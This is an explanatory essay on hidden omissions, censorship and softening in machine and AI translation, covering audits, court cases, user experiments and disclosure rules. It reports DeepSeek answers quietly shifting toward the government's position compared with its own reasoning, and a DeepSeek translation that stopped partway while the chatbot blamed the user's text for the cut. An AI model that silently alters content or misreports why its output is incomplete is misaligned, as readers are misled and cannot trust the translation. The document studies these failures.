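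### What an outside test can prove

A tester can check whether a word causes a cut, without seeing the company's code, by sending the same passage with and without that word. Suppose a service drops a sentence about Xi in all five attempts, but translates it every time when the tester substitutes another politician's name. If the service dropped one sentence in 100 at random, the chance of it dropping that sentence all five times would be one in ten billion. Some systems repeat the same mistake whenever they get the same input, so the tester should also try the name in other sentences. If those sentences disappear too, the name is almost certainly the trigger.

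Repeating a test also helps auditors avoid missing a rule. Between 4% and 5% of the rules found on Tencent did not work every time, perhaps because its servers had different lists or the lists changed quickly.

Establishing why a rule exists is much harder. A company might be following a government order, guessing what officials want or using an old list that nobody has reviewed. Ruo and colleagues found only one rule about erotic content in a random sample of 286. Most concerned political dissidents, Communist Party leaders, the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, the banned Falun Gong movement or criticism of the government. According to Lantern, the researchers concluded that the censors either did not expect anyone to audit the rules or no longer cared about hiding their political purpose. The sample is good evidence that the rules they found were mainly political, but weaker evidence of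 what the censors were thinking. The small number of erotic rules may also partly reflect the texts the researchers used.

An audit of this kind also can't show how many people a rule affects. It counts a rule that catches thousands of messages a day the same as one that only the researchers have ever triggered, and only the company's own records would distinguish them. A filter may also affect users outside China. ChinaFile reported that, as of 2022, Bing's search suggestions for users in the United States and Canada also left out terms that the Chinese government considered sensitive.

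Finally, the method works only if a specific word triggers the edit. If a language model tones down insults in general, as GPT-4o-mini did when paraphrasing, the tester has no single word to isolate.

### Chatbots as translators

Many people now translate with chatbots, which in China also have keyword filters. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), reports that AI developers in China must maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the registration the government requires before a public launch.

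*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined how such filters work. In March 2025 the researchers sent 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, to the chatbots of Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Alibaba. They repeated every test five times and recorded both what appeared on the screen and the data passing between the service and the browser.

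They found filters on the user's question, on the results of a web search and on the answer. Filters on the question were very consistent, but those on the answer were much less so. Sometimes a chatbot displayed part or all of an answer before replacing it with an error message. The browser also received nearly complete answers that it never showed the user. In those cases the model had written the text and a separate program had withheld it, which an outsider could not have known from the screen alone.

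Ablove and colleagues studied open blocking, which users can usually see. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined DeepSeek's answers about 646 politically sensitive topics for less visible changes. DeepSeek returned an error or an empty response for only 12 of them, or under 2%. For the others, the researchers compared the final answer with the reasoning the model had written first. The two matched closely on relatively neutral subjects such as science, but differed much more on subjects such as Covid-19, social rights and environmental protests. Some answers dropped critical language and added wording closer to the government's position.

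Both studies tested answers to questions, and a model that avoids criticising the government in its own words might still translate someone else's criticism faithfully. Evidence about translation seems to be limited to small tests. In *DEEPSEEK TALKS CIRCLES AROUND TIANANMEN SQUARE*, the blogger jinpeili asked DeepSeek to translate part of an English short story that is about the 1989 protests but never names the square. The results were inconsistent. A literary version translated "a mass uprising" as *baoluan*, which means "riot" and implies that the crowd was to blame, while a later version in plain Chinese called it a large-scale protest. One attempt stopped at the third paragraph, and the chatbot suggested that the writer's own text had been cut off.

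None of this proves censorship. The blogger did not test a similar story on a harmless subject or a version that named Tiananmen, and the literary style may explain the more dramatic wording. The truncated attempt still matters because a user without the original might have believed the chatbot's explanation.

### Comparing a translated book with its original

An auditor can check a printed translation for censorship by comparing it with the original, even though there is no filter to test. In *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?*, Streisand, Wustrow and Houmansadr (2023) describe a program they wrote to look for cuts in Chinese editions of foreign books. They note that publishers often make these cuts themselves for fear of punishment, and that many authors learn of them only well after publication.

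The program first uses Google Translate to translate the Chinese edition back into English. It then represents each paragraph of both English texts as an embedding and calculates how similar each original paragraph is to each back-translated one. It rejects pairs whose similarity is below a chosen threshold and looks for the set of one-to-one matches with the highest total similarity.

Suppose an original has three paragraphs, about a playwright's early career, the reaction to his Nobel Prize and his later novels. The Chinese edition has only two. The similarity scores below are invented, and the threshold is 0.50.

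| Original paragraph | Back-translated paragraph A | Back-translated paragraph B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Early career | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 2. Nobel Prize | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 3. Later novels | 0.35 | 0.74 |

Matching paragraph 1 with A and paragraph 3 with B gives a total of 1.65. The next best choice, which matches paragraph 2 with B instead, gives 1.49. The program therefore chooses the first arrangement and leaves paragraph 2 unmatched, which suggests that someone cut it. The one-to-one rule stops two originals from sharing a match. Without it, the program would report nothing missing, because paragraph 2 and A are about the same playwright and are similar enough to pass the threshold.

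The program then repeats the process on the sentences within each matched pair. Paragraph 3, for example, scored only 0.74 with B. If two of its three sentences have close matches and the third has none, the program marks the third as possibly cut. It marks sentences with weak matches as possibly altered. A person then checks the results.

Streisand and colleagues examined one chapter in the Chinese edition of Sabina Knight's *Chinese Literature: A Very Short Introduction*. They found that five paragraphs, 31 sentences and one word had been cut, and one word had been changed. The 31 sentences include those in the missing paragraphs, and a sentence on two topics counts twice, so the number of different sentences may be slightly lower. Fourteen of the cuts concerned Gao Xingjian, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2000. Others concerned the Cultural Revolution, the Tiananmen killings,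 the sale of blood plasma in Henan province and book censorship.

The cuts are concentrated on sensitive topics, so ordinary carelessness is unlikely to explain them. The study is less informative about the program's accuracy, because it covers only one chapter and gives no figures for missed cuts or false alarms.

The one-to-one rule also causes errors. If a translator splits "Wear whatever you want, don't wait until you are my age" into two sentences, the program can match only one of them. Streisand and colleagues suggest joining an unmatched sentence to its neighbour and checking whether the similarity rises. Back-translation adds another risk because Google Translate could drop a sentence that the Chinese edition contains. Like other methods based on similarity, this one is better at finding missing passages than at finding a missing "not".

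The researchers also gave ChatGPT one passage about Gao with its incomplete translation. It identified the missing material, and the possible reasons it gave for the omission included censorship and a wish to be concise. When they supplied a complete translation, it correctly found nothing missing. A single passage isn't enough to judge how reliably ChatGPT detects omissions.

### Finding failed pages among four million

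A provider with access to its own output can look for failures without knowing what triggers them. Source Library, an online collection of historical books, holds about 4.25 million machine-translated pages. It audited its translations for "collapse", a severe omission that reduces the translation of a page to a fragment. One page of a book printed in 1589 has about 20 lines of Latin and Greek on the monuments of Athens, but its translation contained only a note about the previous page and the word "structure".

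Nobody could read every page, so the auditors compared the length of each translation with the length of its source. This flagged 51,227 pages, or 1.2%. When they read some of these pages, they found two mistakes in their method.

They had also flagged translations much longer than the source, assuming the model had repeated itself. But one Chinese character often needs several English words, so a faithful English translation can have about three times as many characters as its source. Of 1,258 such flags in published books, only 32 were genuine.

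The other mistake came from the software that converts scanned pages into text. On one page it repeated an accent mark thousands of times, so a good translation looked far too short by comparison. The auditors corrected both mistakes by flagging a translation only if it was short in absolute terms as well as relative to its source. That reduced the estimate to about 25,000 pages, or 0.59%.

Even this figure overstated the number of translation failures. About 11,800 of the pages were Tibetan, and in a sample of these, 87% had faulty source text, often one syllable repeated for thousands of characters, which left the model nothing meaningful to translate. If the sample is typical, excluding the pages with faulty source text leaves about 15,000, or 0.35% of the collection.

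Page length was the best predictor of collapse. Collapsed pages had a median of 11,374 characters of source text, compared with 1,751 for healthy pages from the same books. Pages that began mid-sentence were no more likely to collapse, although that had seemed to explain the page about Athens. Chance also played a part, since the model fully translated a second scan of the Athens passage in the same book.

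The collapse rate also depended heavily on the model. Source Library used several versions of Google's Gemini, and on Latin pages the older low-cost model collapsed 0.378% of the time, compared with 0.035% for a stronger one. The auditors used a stronger model to retranslate 556 pages in published books. They replaced a page only if the new version was measurably better, and kept the old version in case the test was wrong. They couldn't repair one page of Aelian's *On the Nature of Animals* because a separate content filter blocked it.

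Length is a good test for collapse because so much text is lost. It would not detect one missing sentence on a full page, since translations normally vary in length by more than that. The 0.59% figure therefore does not cover smaller omissions, which may well be more common. Collapse is easy for readers to notice when a translated page contains only one word, but harder when the model summarises a long page instead of translating it, because the result is short but readable.

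Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus did most of the audit under a person's direction and made both measurement mistakes. Checking Gemini with another company's model reduced the risk that both would miss the same errors, but the auditors found the false alarms only by reading pages.

### An edit that the customer chooses

Some edits need no audit because the provider documents them. Microsoft's Azure Translator, a service that developers build into their own websites and programs, has a profanity setting. By default, the translation keeps the profanity. Developers can instead have the service replace profane words with asterisks, put labels around them that their software can detect, or delete them without a replacement.

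Microsoft's documentation gives the example of a Spanish sentence that swears about a car. If the service replaces the swear word with asterisks, the English reads "What a *** car". If it deletes the word, the English reads "What a car", which sounds like admiration. The developer chose the deletion setting, but a reader of the website may never learn that it exists.

Microsoft warns that even with the default setting, a translation may sound ruder or milder than the source, because cultures differ over which words are profane.

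Deleting swear words could suit a children's game, where a missing one rarely matters. Asterisks would be safer in a complaints system because they show where a word was removed.

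## Reported cases, and whether users notice

An audit can show that a service alters text, but not whether anyone acted on the altered version. Court cases are better evidence of whether anyone did, because one person has relied on a translation and another has a reason to check it.

### A chatbot's offer in a witness letter

In October 2026 a British immigration tribunal decided the appeal of a man known as AA, whose claim for protection the government had refused. A witness, YR, had written a letter saying the two had been politically active together in Egypt and that AA belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood. The letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format" or "more neutral wording".

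In *AA v SOSHD*, the barrister Lee (2026) quotes the judge's account. YR first said that someone had helped him write the letter and that his daughter had translated it. The judge noticed the odd final sentence and asked whether YR had used AI. YR then explained that he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it and asked his daughter to compare the two versions.

The fault was an addition, not an omission or a mistranslation, and any English reader could see it. The judge thought it unfortunate that AA's solicitors had not spotted it before filing the letter. Only someone who reads Arabic could have found a missing or softened sentence, and ideally that person would not be a relative of the witness.

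The lawyer opposing the appeal objected that YR's evidence about AA's political involvement went further than AA's own. A translation that strengthened YR's words could produce that kind of discrepancy, though nothing in the passages Lee quotes suggests that ChatGPT's did. The lawyer did not argue that the letter deserved less weight because ChatGPT had translated it, so the case does not settle how much weight such a translation should get.

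### Consent to a search

Omissions played a part in a Pennsylvania drugs case. In December 2018 a state trooper, Jeremy Hoy, stopped a driver named Vismani Carmenates, who spoke only a few words of English. They talked through Google Translate, passing Hoy's phone back and forth. Dubow (2021) describes the conversation in the state Superior Court's opinion, *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates*. On the patrol car's video, Carmenates gives long answers in Spanish about his travel plans. The app left many of them untranslated and reduced others to short nonsense, such as "you already see the see a bear for the girl". This may be because the app stopped recording and began translating whenever a speaker paused mid-sentence.

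Hoy testified that he had no problems understanding the answers. Even without knowing Spanish, he could have noticed that a long answer had produced only a few English words or none. Source Library used the same clue to find collapsed pages.

The court ruled that Carmenates had not validly consented to a search, so prosecutors could not use the 39 pounds of marijuana that Hoy found. The missing answers were only part of the reason. Hoy had asked to "see" the luggage, not to search it, and had never said that Carmenates could refuse. He also did not use the Spanish consent form he had in his car. A smaller panel of the same court had found the consent valid in 2020.

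*United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*, a June 2018 order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, involves a mistranslation rather than an omission. A trooper typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop for a driver to read. He testified that he had typed "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Google Translate turned the first version into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which asks whether he may look for the car.

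Translating the Spanish back into English gave "Can I find the car". The trooper could have checked this at the roadside in seconds. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, also said nine times that he did not understand, according to an interpreter who reviewed the recording. Nobody had kept a record of the typed questions or their translations, so the court could not be sure what Cruz-Zamora had agreed to, and it excluded the drugs from evidence. The judge accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a search.

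Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent* (2021) describes an unflagged edit in a similar case. A trooper asked a driver named Ramirez-Mendoza for permission to search her car, and Google Translate turned his question into a statement that he would like to search it. The translation kept the subject but made the request sound more like an order. The court noticed the change in a transcript of the stop and considered it strong evidence of coercion. A back-translation might have revealed the change to the trooper at the time.

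### "Hold the kidney medicine"

The best-known medical example comes from a test rather than a reported injury. According to Medical Xpress (2019), researchers gave Google Translate a doctor's instruction to "hold the kidney medicine", meaning to stop taking it. Google Translate turned this into an instruction to keep the medication in Spanish and to keep taking it in Chinese. The researchers judged both errors life-threatening. These are mistranslations, and the doctor could have prevented them by writing "stop taking".

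The test covered 100 sets of instructions for patients leaving an emergency department. Translators put the results back into English so that the researchers could compare them with the originals. According to a summary by the medical publisher NEJM, 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues later tested ChatGPT-4 as well as Google Translate on such instructions in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese, but did less well in Russian.

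### Why unnoticed omissions leave no cases

Reported cases are a poor guide to which faults are common. The tribunal and roadside cases had visible signs of trouble, such as a chatbot's offer, a nonsensical answer or a driver who kept saying he did not understand. The drivers also had lawyers with a strong reason to examine the translations. Without the camera in Hoy's car, the court would have had to rely on the two men's memories of the conversation, and Hoy remembered no problems.

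Suppose police translations contain 1,000 nonsensical sentences and 1,000 clean omissions a year, and people notice 20% of the nonsense but only 1% of the omissions. They would report 200 cases of nonsense and ten omissions, so nonsense would look 20 times as common as omissions, even though the two were equally frequent.

Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, gives a hypothetical example of an error that might never be discovered. A patient uses an idiom for pressure in the chest, the AI translates it as "discomfort", and the doctor postpones further tests. If the patient later had a heart attack, an investigator would probably question the doctor's judgement before questioning the translation. The scarcity of reported injuries is therefore weak evidence that AI medical translations are safe.

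### What a back-translation can reveal

Experiments can avoid this bias because the researchers know which translations are faulty. Several have tested back-translation, which Streisand and colleagues used to look for cuts in Chinese editions of foreign books. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) describes it as a common check among ordinary users, most of whom have to do it by hand because apps lack a dedicated function. The paper also notes that experts still debate whether the method is sound.

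Translating a message back into its original language can work well for detecting a missing sentence. Suppose a police officer writes to a Portuguese witness, "Please bring your brother on Monday. Do not speak to your neighbour before then." If the Portuguese translation omits the second sentence, the translation back into English will contain only the request about the brother, and the officer can see the gap without knowing any Portuguese.

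Translating the text back may not reveal a shorter omission. If a doctor writes "Take one tablet twice a day" and the translation loses "a day", the system translating it back might supply those words because they so often follow "twice". The doctor would see a perfect sentence, while the patient might take two tablets and stop. Back-translation can hide mistranslations in the same way. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of manuals for farm machinery, cites the idiom "tit for tat", which can come back perfectly from a bad translation. The mistranslated kidney instruction could also go unnoticed, since the Spanish verb *mantener* can come back as either "keep" or "hold".

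Back-translation can also create false alarms. "Traga o seu irmão" is correct Portuguese for "Bring your brother", but *seu* can also mean "his", so the officer might get back "Bring his brother" and reject a good translation. If a model softens insults, it may do so when translating back, and the officer could not tell which translation had softened the insult.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) gives some idea of how often this check flags translations that have no serious error. The researchers used a program to compare Pali passages with their back-translations, for a set of 3,000 translations that was not a random sample. Reviewing the 20% that looked worst would have caught 67% of the major errors, but only 139 of those 600 translations (23%) contained one. A score that did not use back-translation found slightly more major errors,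 147.

Back-translation is also better for comparing services than for checking one sentence. *INVAR-Agri* reports that scores based on the meaning of back-translations agreed well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. It also mentions an earlier study of 52 users, in which back-translation made people more confident without improving their translations.

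### Doctors with scores or back-translations

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested whether back-translation helps doctors judge machine translations. They used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions into Chinese, and bilingual doctors rated each translation for accuracy and risk. Then 65 doctors who knew no Chinese decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with one of two aids. Thirty-five saw a back-translation, and the other 30 saw an automatic quality program's verdict, for example that the translation kept most of the meaning.

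The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy, which rewards a right decision and penalises a wrong one in proportion to how sure the doctor was. The quality verdicts raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation made no significant difference: the average was 7.9 before and 8.6 after.

The result was reversed for dangerous translations. The table shows the share of doctors who made the right decision about four of the instructions.

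| Subject of the instruction | Risk from the Chinese translation | With back-translation | With quality verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Starting two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Avoiding certain painkillers | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Doctors given the quality verdicts did better on sound translations, while those given back-translations did better on flawed ones. False alarms may explain part of this difference, because a clumsy back-translation can make a good translation look bad. More seriously, of nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk, the quality program labelled two as consistent with the source.

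The doctors rated how confident they would be using each tool at work, giving the quality program 2.6 out of 5 and Google Translate with back-translation 1.6, even though back-translation caught more of the dangerous errors. The experiment used one language pair and sentences chosen partly for their difficulty, and both tools are now several years old, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast.

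### Feedback for people who know only the source language

A larger choice of aids was available to the 73 English speakers whom Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, recruited in the United States. They knew little or no Spanish. For each of 20 sentences of Covid-19 advice, they decided whether a Spanish translation was safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer. Half the translations were safe. The researchers had altered correct translations to create the errors. Participants decided once without help and again with one of four kinds of feedback:

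- **Error highlights:** a program coloured suspicious words in the Spanish.
- **Explanation:** an LLM described the quality of the translation in a few sentences.
- **Back-translation:** Google Translate put the Spanish back into English.
- **Question table:** an LLM asked questions about the original and answered them from both the original and the back-translation, with a different colour where the answers disagreed.

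For the officer's letter, one question might be "Whom should the witness not speak to?" The answer in the original is "your neighbour", but a back-translation without the second sentence contains no answer. The table highlights a gap the officer might overlook in a longer letter.

| Feedback | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
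| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |

Everything except the highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The question table had the best results, although its lead over back-translation could be due to chance. People using the table were still wrong almost a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if they had guessed. Most groups recognised good translations more reliably than bad ones.

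People found the explanations as helpful as the back-translations and question tables, giving all three an average of 4.39 out of 5. But the explanations led people to abandon right decisions nearly twice as often as the other two did. With an explanation, the user has to trust another AI's verdict, whereas the other two provide English text to compare.

The highlights marked words in a language the participants could not read, which was an obvious handicap. They also cannot mark an omission. When the program found nothing wrong, participants saw a message that the AI had not detected any errors, which could be falsely reassuring if a whole sentence was missing.

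### Feedback for people who read only the translation

The doctors and the English speakers knew what the source said. The police officer can't read the Portuguese statement, so translating her English version back would only give her another text she can't read. Ki and colleagues accept that back-translation would not suit such readers and that the question table would need a different design. A second English translation from an unrelated system might help her more. In the Pali audit, most passages with a major error had it in only one model's translation, so comparing translations would often have revealed a difference, though not which version was right.

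Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied people closer to the officer's position. Most of the 45 participants were proficient in English, and their French ranged from basic to fluent. They heard French recordings and saw an English machine translation of each sentence. For each of 16 passages, they chose which sentences to send to a professional translator, and a program then used the resulting English to answer a question. Participants earned up to 12 points for a right answer, less a deduction for each sentence sent, and lost six points if they missed the sentence that caused a wrong answer.

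One group had no extra help, another saw a written transcript of the French, and a third saw highlights on suspicious English words.

| Help | Right answers | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| French transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Error highlights | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Participants gave the most right answers here when they had highlights, probably because they could read the highlighted text. The program that made the highlights also had a correct English version of the recording, which no ordinary service would have. The score was low because participants sent almost anything highlighted for retranslation. Han and colleagues treat this as over-reliance, which is fair under their scoring. The same caution could be sensible in a police station, where charging the wrong person with a crime is far worse than paying to retranslate an extra sentence.

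Participants with intermediate or fluent French improved with practice, but the 13 with basic French did not, and increasingly sent extra sentences to avoid the penalty. Across all participants, incomplete or unnatural English was among the easiest signs of error to learn. This suggests that users may learn to spot a sentence that breaks off halfway, but it is little evidence about whether they would notice one that is missing entirely, which none of these experiments was designed to study.

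Having been misled before may not help users much either. In the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, visitors learned after each choice whether they had picked the right picture. Those shown misleading translations tried comparing the Spanish with the English more often, but this did not help the ones without good Spanish. Willingness to use the system again averaged 2.90 out of 5 among visitors shown misleading translations, and 3.00 among those whose translations contained harmless errors of meaning.

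Withholding doubtful translations would prevent some of these mistakes, but *Translation in the Hands of Many* cites earlier research which found that withholding them made users uncomfortable and that users preferred warnings. A warning gives the officer a reason to call an interpreter, if one is available and the same warning doesn't appear on every page.

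## What AI translators should disclose

The police officer reading the Portuguese statement in English would be much safer if someone told her that a sentence was missing. As of December 2026, the main rules on AI translation require a person to check the translation or a company to disclose that AI was involved, but they don't require anyone to tell the reader about omissions.

### Laws in force

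American health care has the most direct rule. Hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal money must give patients with limited English meaningful access to their services. As of 20 July 2026, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* required a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text was critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy was essential, or if the source contained complex, technical or non-literal language. Instructions for taking an antibiotic would need this review.

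According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'*, the health department justified its proposal on the grounds that every study it had reviewed found unacceptable error rates. The proposal defined machine translation as automatic and text-based, sometimes with speech as input or output. The status of live AI interpreting is less clear. Mondaq's legal commentary *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* concludes that the framework neither clearly covers nor excludes AI. But when a patient needs interpreting, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter, who has to follow the profession's ethical principles. It is hard to see how a program could meet that requirement by itself.

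The regulation doesn't specify how the translator should review the draft, so someone who reads only the Spanish version could approve instructions that are missing the words "for ten days". This part of the regulation also doesn't require the hospital to tell the patient that a machine produced the first draft, though a patient with a properly checked translation has little need to know.

Its provision on human stand-ins would be a good model for AI. In an emergency, a hospital may rely on an unqualified adult until an interpreter arrives. The interpreter then confirms or supplements what the stand-in conveyed. A hospital that has to use a translation app overnight could have an interpreter do the same check later if it kept a record of the conversation.

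The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on notices. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, so the whole article is now in force. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

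"Providers", who put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name, must ensure that people know when they are interacting with AI, unless that is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. "Deployers", who use a system in their work, must visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

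The Act exempts systems from marking their output if they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed AI translations and summaries as changes of meaning that need a mark. The final version, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), moved translations to the list of exempt edits, alongside spellchecking, but kept summaries among the changes that need a mark. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in its commentary *EU AI Act* (2026), counts this among the commercially significant changes.

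The exemption is based on the assumption that translation doesn't change the meaning. Under the guidelines' test, an edit is no longer standard if it materially affects the meaning, style or intent of the text. A translation that turned "a filthy whore" into "a horrible woman" ought to fail that test, but nobody would think to apply it without first noticing the change. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could take a different view. In practice, readers lose little from the exemption, because a mark would only have shown that AI produced the text.

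A newspaper that publishes an AI translation may still need a visible label. The European Commission lists a translated article as an example of a text that needs no label because a person has reviewed it, which implies that an unreviewed translation on a public matter would need one. The reviewer must examine the substance and at least check the facts. That standard is demanding for false statements but weak for omissions, because a translation can leave out an important fact and still be accurate in everything it contains.

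Article 50 helps the police officer even less, because it exempts systems that the law authorises for investigating crime from the marking duty. The provider of a virtual assistant that takes statements from the public must still make sure that the witness knows she is dealing with AI. But that duty does not help the officer who later reads the English version find out what it leaves out.

### Guidance for AI interpreting

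The SAFE-AI Task Force, which interpreting companies, interpreters and academics set up in 2023, has published voluntary guidance on AI interpreting. Its announcement (SAFE-AI Task Force, 2024) lists five principles: autonomy for users, safety and wellbeing, transparent operations, human oversight, and privacy and security. *Interpreting with Integrity* (SAFE-AI Task Force, 2024), a presentation from October 2024, words the principles differently and asks for transparency about the quality of the interpreting as well as the technology. Information about quality is closer to what a reader needs than a notice that AI was used.

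The presentation also contains a procedure for choosing an interpreter. The institution should use a human interpreter unless the conversation is low-risk. It can use AI if the conversation is low-risk and simple. If the conversation is low-risk but complex, it should use AI under human oversight, or a human interpreter if the AI's output isn't good enough. The task force's survey found similar caution among people who use interpreters. Of 243 respondents, 54% considered automated interpreting mostly or totally suitable for low-risk conversations, but only 16% said the same of high-risk ones.

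The outcome then depends on what counts as low risk. In August 2025 the task force released the first part of an evaluation toolkit with the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (CoSET), a group that represents deaf people's interests in AI. According to Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*, it contains five checklists and a matrix of risk factors on a five-point scale, but deliberately leaves each organisation to define high and low risk for itself. This makes some sense because a hospital knows its own patients better than a task force does, but the organisation making the decision would also save money by calling a conversation low-risk.

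The two groups followed the toolkit with a risk framework for automated interpreting, which they planned to present at a summit in April 2026. Its guiding idea is that technology should expand access without creating dangerous misunderstandings. MultiLingual's announcement, *CoSET SAFE AI Task Force Proposes a Risk Framework for Automated Interpreting*, gives no thresholds or disclosure rules. Like the guidance and the toolkit, the framework is non-binding advice.

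### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version tells them to translate, paraphrase or summarise sensitive text that the user has supplied, even if they wouldn't write such text themselves. A model that followed this rule would translate the neighbour's insult. The result must not add harmful details that the user didn't provide, and a narrow class of prohibited content remains excluded.

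However, the rule concerns whether to do the task, not what to tell the reader if part of it remains undone. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec is a target, usually zero to three months ahead of current models, and that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. The Model Spec also covers only the model, not the whole product, so a separate filter that deletes a sentence after the model has translated it could fall outside these rules.

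Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closer to a rule on disclosure. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons for declining all or part of a task, but it should be open about declining. Under the constitution, Claude is being dishonest if it passes off a deliberately weakened answer as its best. Businesses that build services on Claude can narrow what it helps with, but they can't stop it from telling users what it won't help with, so that users can look elsewhere.

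Under these rules, Claude could refuse to translate the insult or leave a marked gap, but it couldn't knowingly write "a horrible woman" and present that as a faithful translation. The word "knowingly" is the weak point, because a model that learned in training to soften language may do so without intending to, and an accidental omission isn't a refusal.

### Why "translated by AI" is not enough

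Suppose that all four faulty translations of the witness statement carried the label "Translated by AI". The officer would see the same words above each of them, and also above a perfect translation. If every machine translation carries the label, then

*P*(omission | label) = *P*(omission),

where *P*(omission) is the system's usual rate for documents of this kind. The label gives her no reason to suspect one page more than another.

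A label still has some value. An officer who believed that a trained interpreter had translated the statement would learn otherwise, and might ask for one. But the museum visitors in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues relied on faulty English because they didn't know what else to do, and a label would not have given them an alternative.

Machine-readable marks help even less with finding omissions. They are meant to show that content is artificial, and the European Commission does not require providers to keep a full history of how that content changed. A summary would therefore carry the same mark whether it was excellent or left out half the file.

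A reader can act on a note such as "[one sentence not translated]" without knowing whether a person or a program translated the text.

### Four duties and who should bear them

At least four duties are called transparency, and fulfilling one does not fulfil the others. They also fall on different parties. The developer trains the model. The operator runs a translation service built on it, and may add filters or split documents into chunks. The institution, such as a police force or a hospital, uses the service in its work. One company may be both developer and operator.

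| Duty | Who should bear it | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Say that a machine translated | The institution, using a label from the operator | The speaker beforehand, the reader on the document, and overseers through the file |
| Mark deliberate cuts | Whoever chose the filter or setting, or the developer if the model itself declines | The reader, at the gap, and the speaker if it was their words |
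| Report doubtful or uncovered passages | The operator runs the checks and the institution arranges a review | A bilingual reviewer first, then the reader if doubt remains |
| Keep the source, linked to the translation | The institution stores it and the operator supplies the links | The reader, the speaker's lawyer and overseers, when they need to check |

Speakers should know before the conversation begins that a machine will translate what they say. A witness, for example, can then use short sentences, avoid idioms or ask for a human interpreter. A label disclosing the use of AI must also stay with the text. In the immigration appeal of AA, the judge suspected that AI had been used only because ChatGPT's closing offer was still in the letter. The EU's test for a clear notice would be useful here. People must be able to notice it in normal use, so a line in the manual or the terms of use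 is not enough.

A mark for a deliberate cut should show where the cut is, how much is missing and roughly why, as in "[one sentence removed by content filter]". Whoever chose to make the cut is responsible for disclosing it. Microsoft offers customers a setting that deletes profanity, but a company that selects it for its website knows its readers and should tell them. If an outside filter and the model both remove text, each needs its own way to report its cuts to the operator. Otherwise the operator can't produce a complete record of the translation.

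Softening that a model learned in training isn't deliberate, but a developer that has measured it and doesn't disclose it has chosen not to. The developer should publish how often the model softens text, in which languages and for which kinds of content. An operator could then warn a police force before it buys the service, and the force could test the service on old statements with known translations.

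An AI translator should flag passages it may have misinterpreted, perhaps because of a local idiom, and parts of the source that seem to be missing from the translation. A human interpreter can point out either problem, but Lopez Vera observes that AI output sounds equally confident whether or not it is right. When omissions are rare, most automatic alarms about them are false, so a bilingual reviewer should normally check the alarms before the reader sees them.

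A useful report would also describe the check, as in "The program matched 212 of 214 sentences. It does not detect softened wording." The reviewer could then go straight to the two unmatched sentences, and would know that even a full match wouldn't prove the tone was right. "No errors found" would be much less useful, particularly to a reader who doesn't know what the program looked for.

An AI translator should keep the source and link each translated sentence to the original sentence, or to the right moment in a recording. Without these links, a bilingual lawyer might have to listen to a three-hour interview to check one answer. With such a record, the Kansas court could also have seen what the trooper had asked.

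Keeping a record carries the largest privacy risk of these duties. Lopez Vera points out that commercial translation services often send patients' speech to outside servers, where others might keep it or use it for training. The institution should therefore hold the record itself, under the same access rules and deletion dates as the rest of the file. A tourist's request for directions doesn't justify keeping a recording at all.

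### The argument for telling readers

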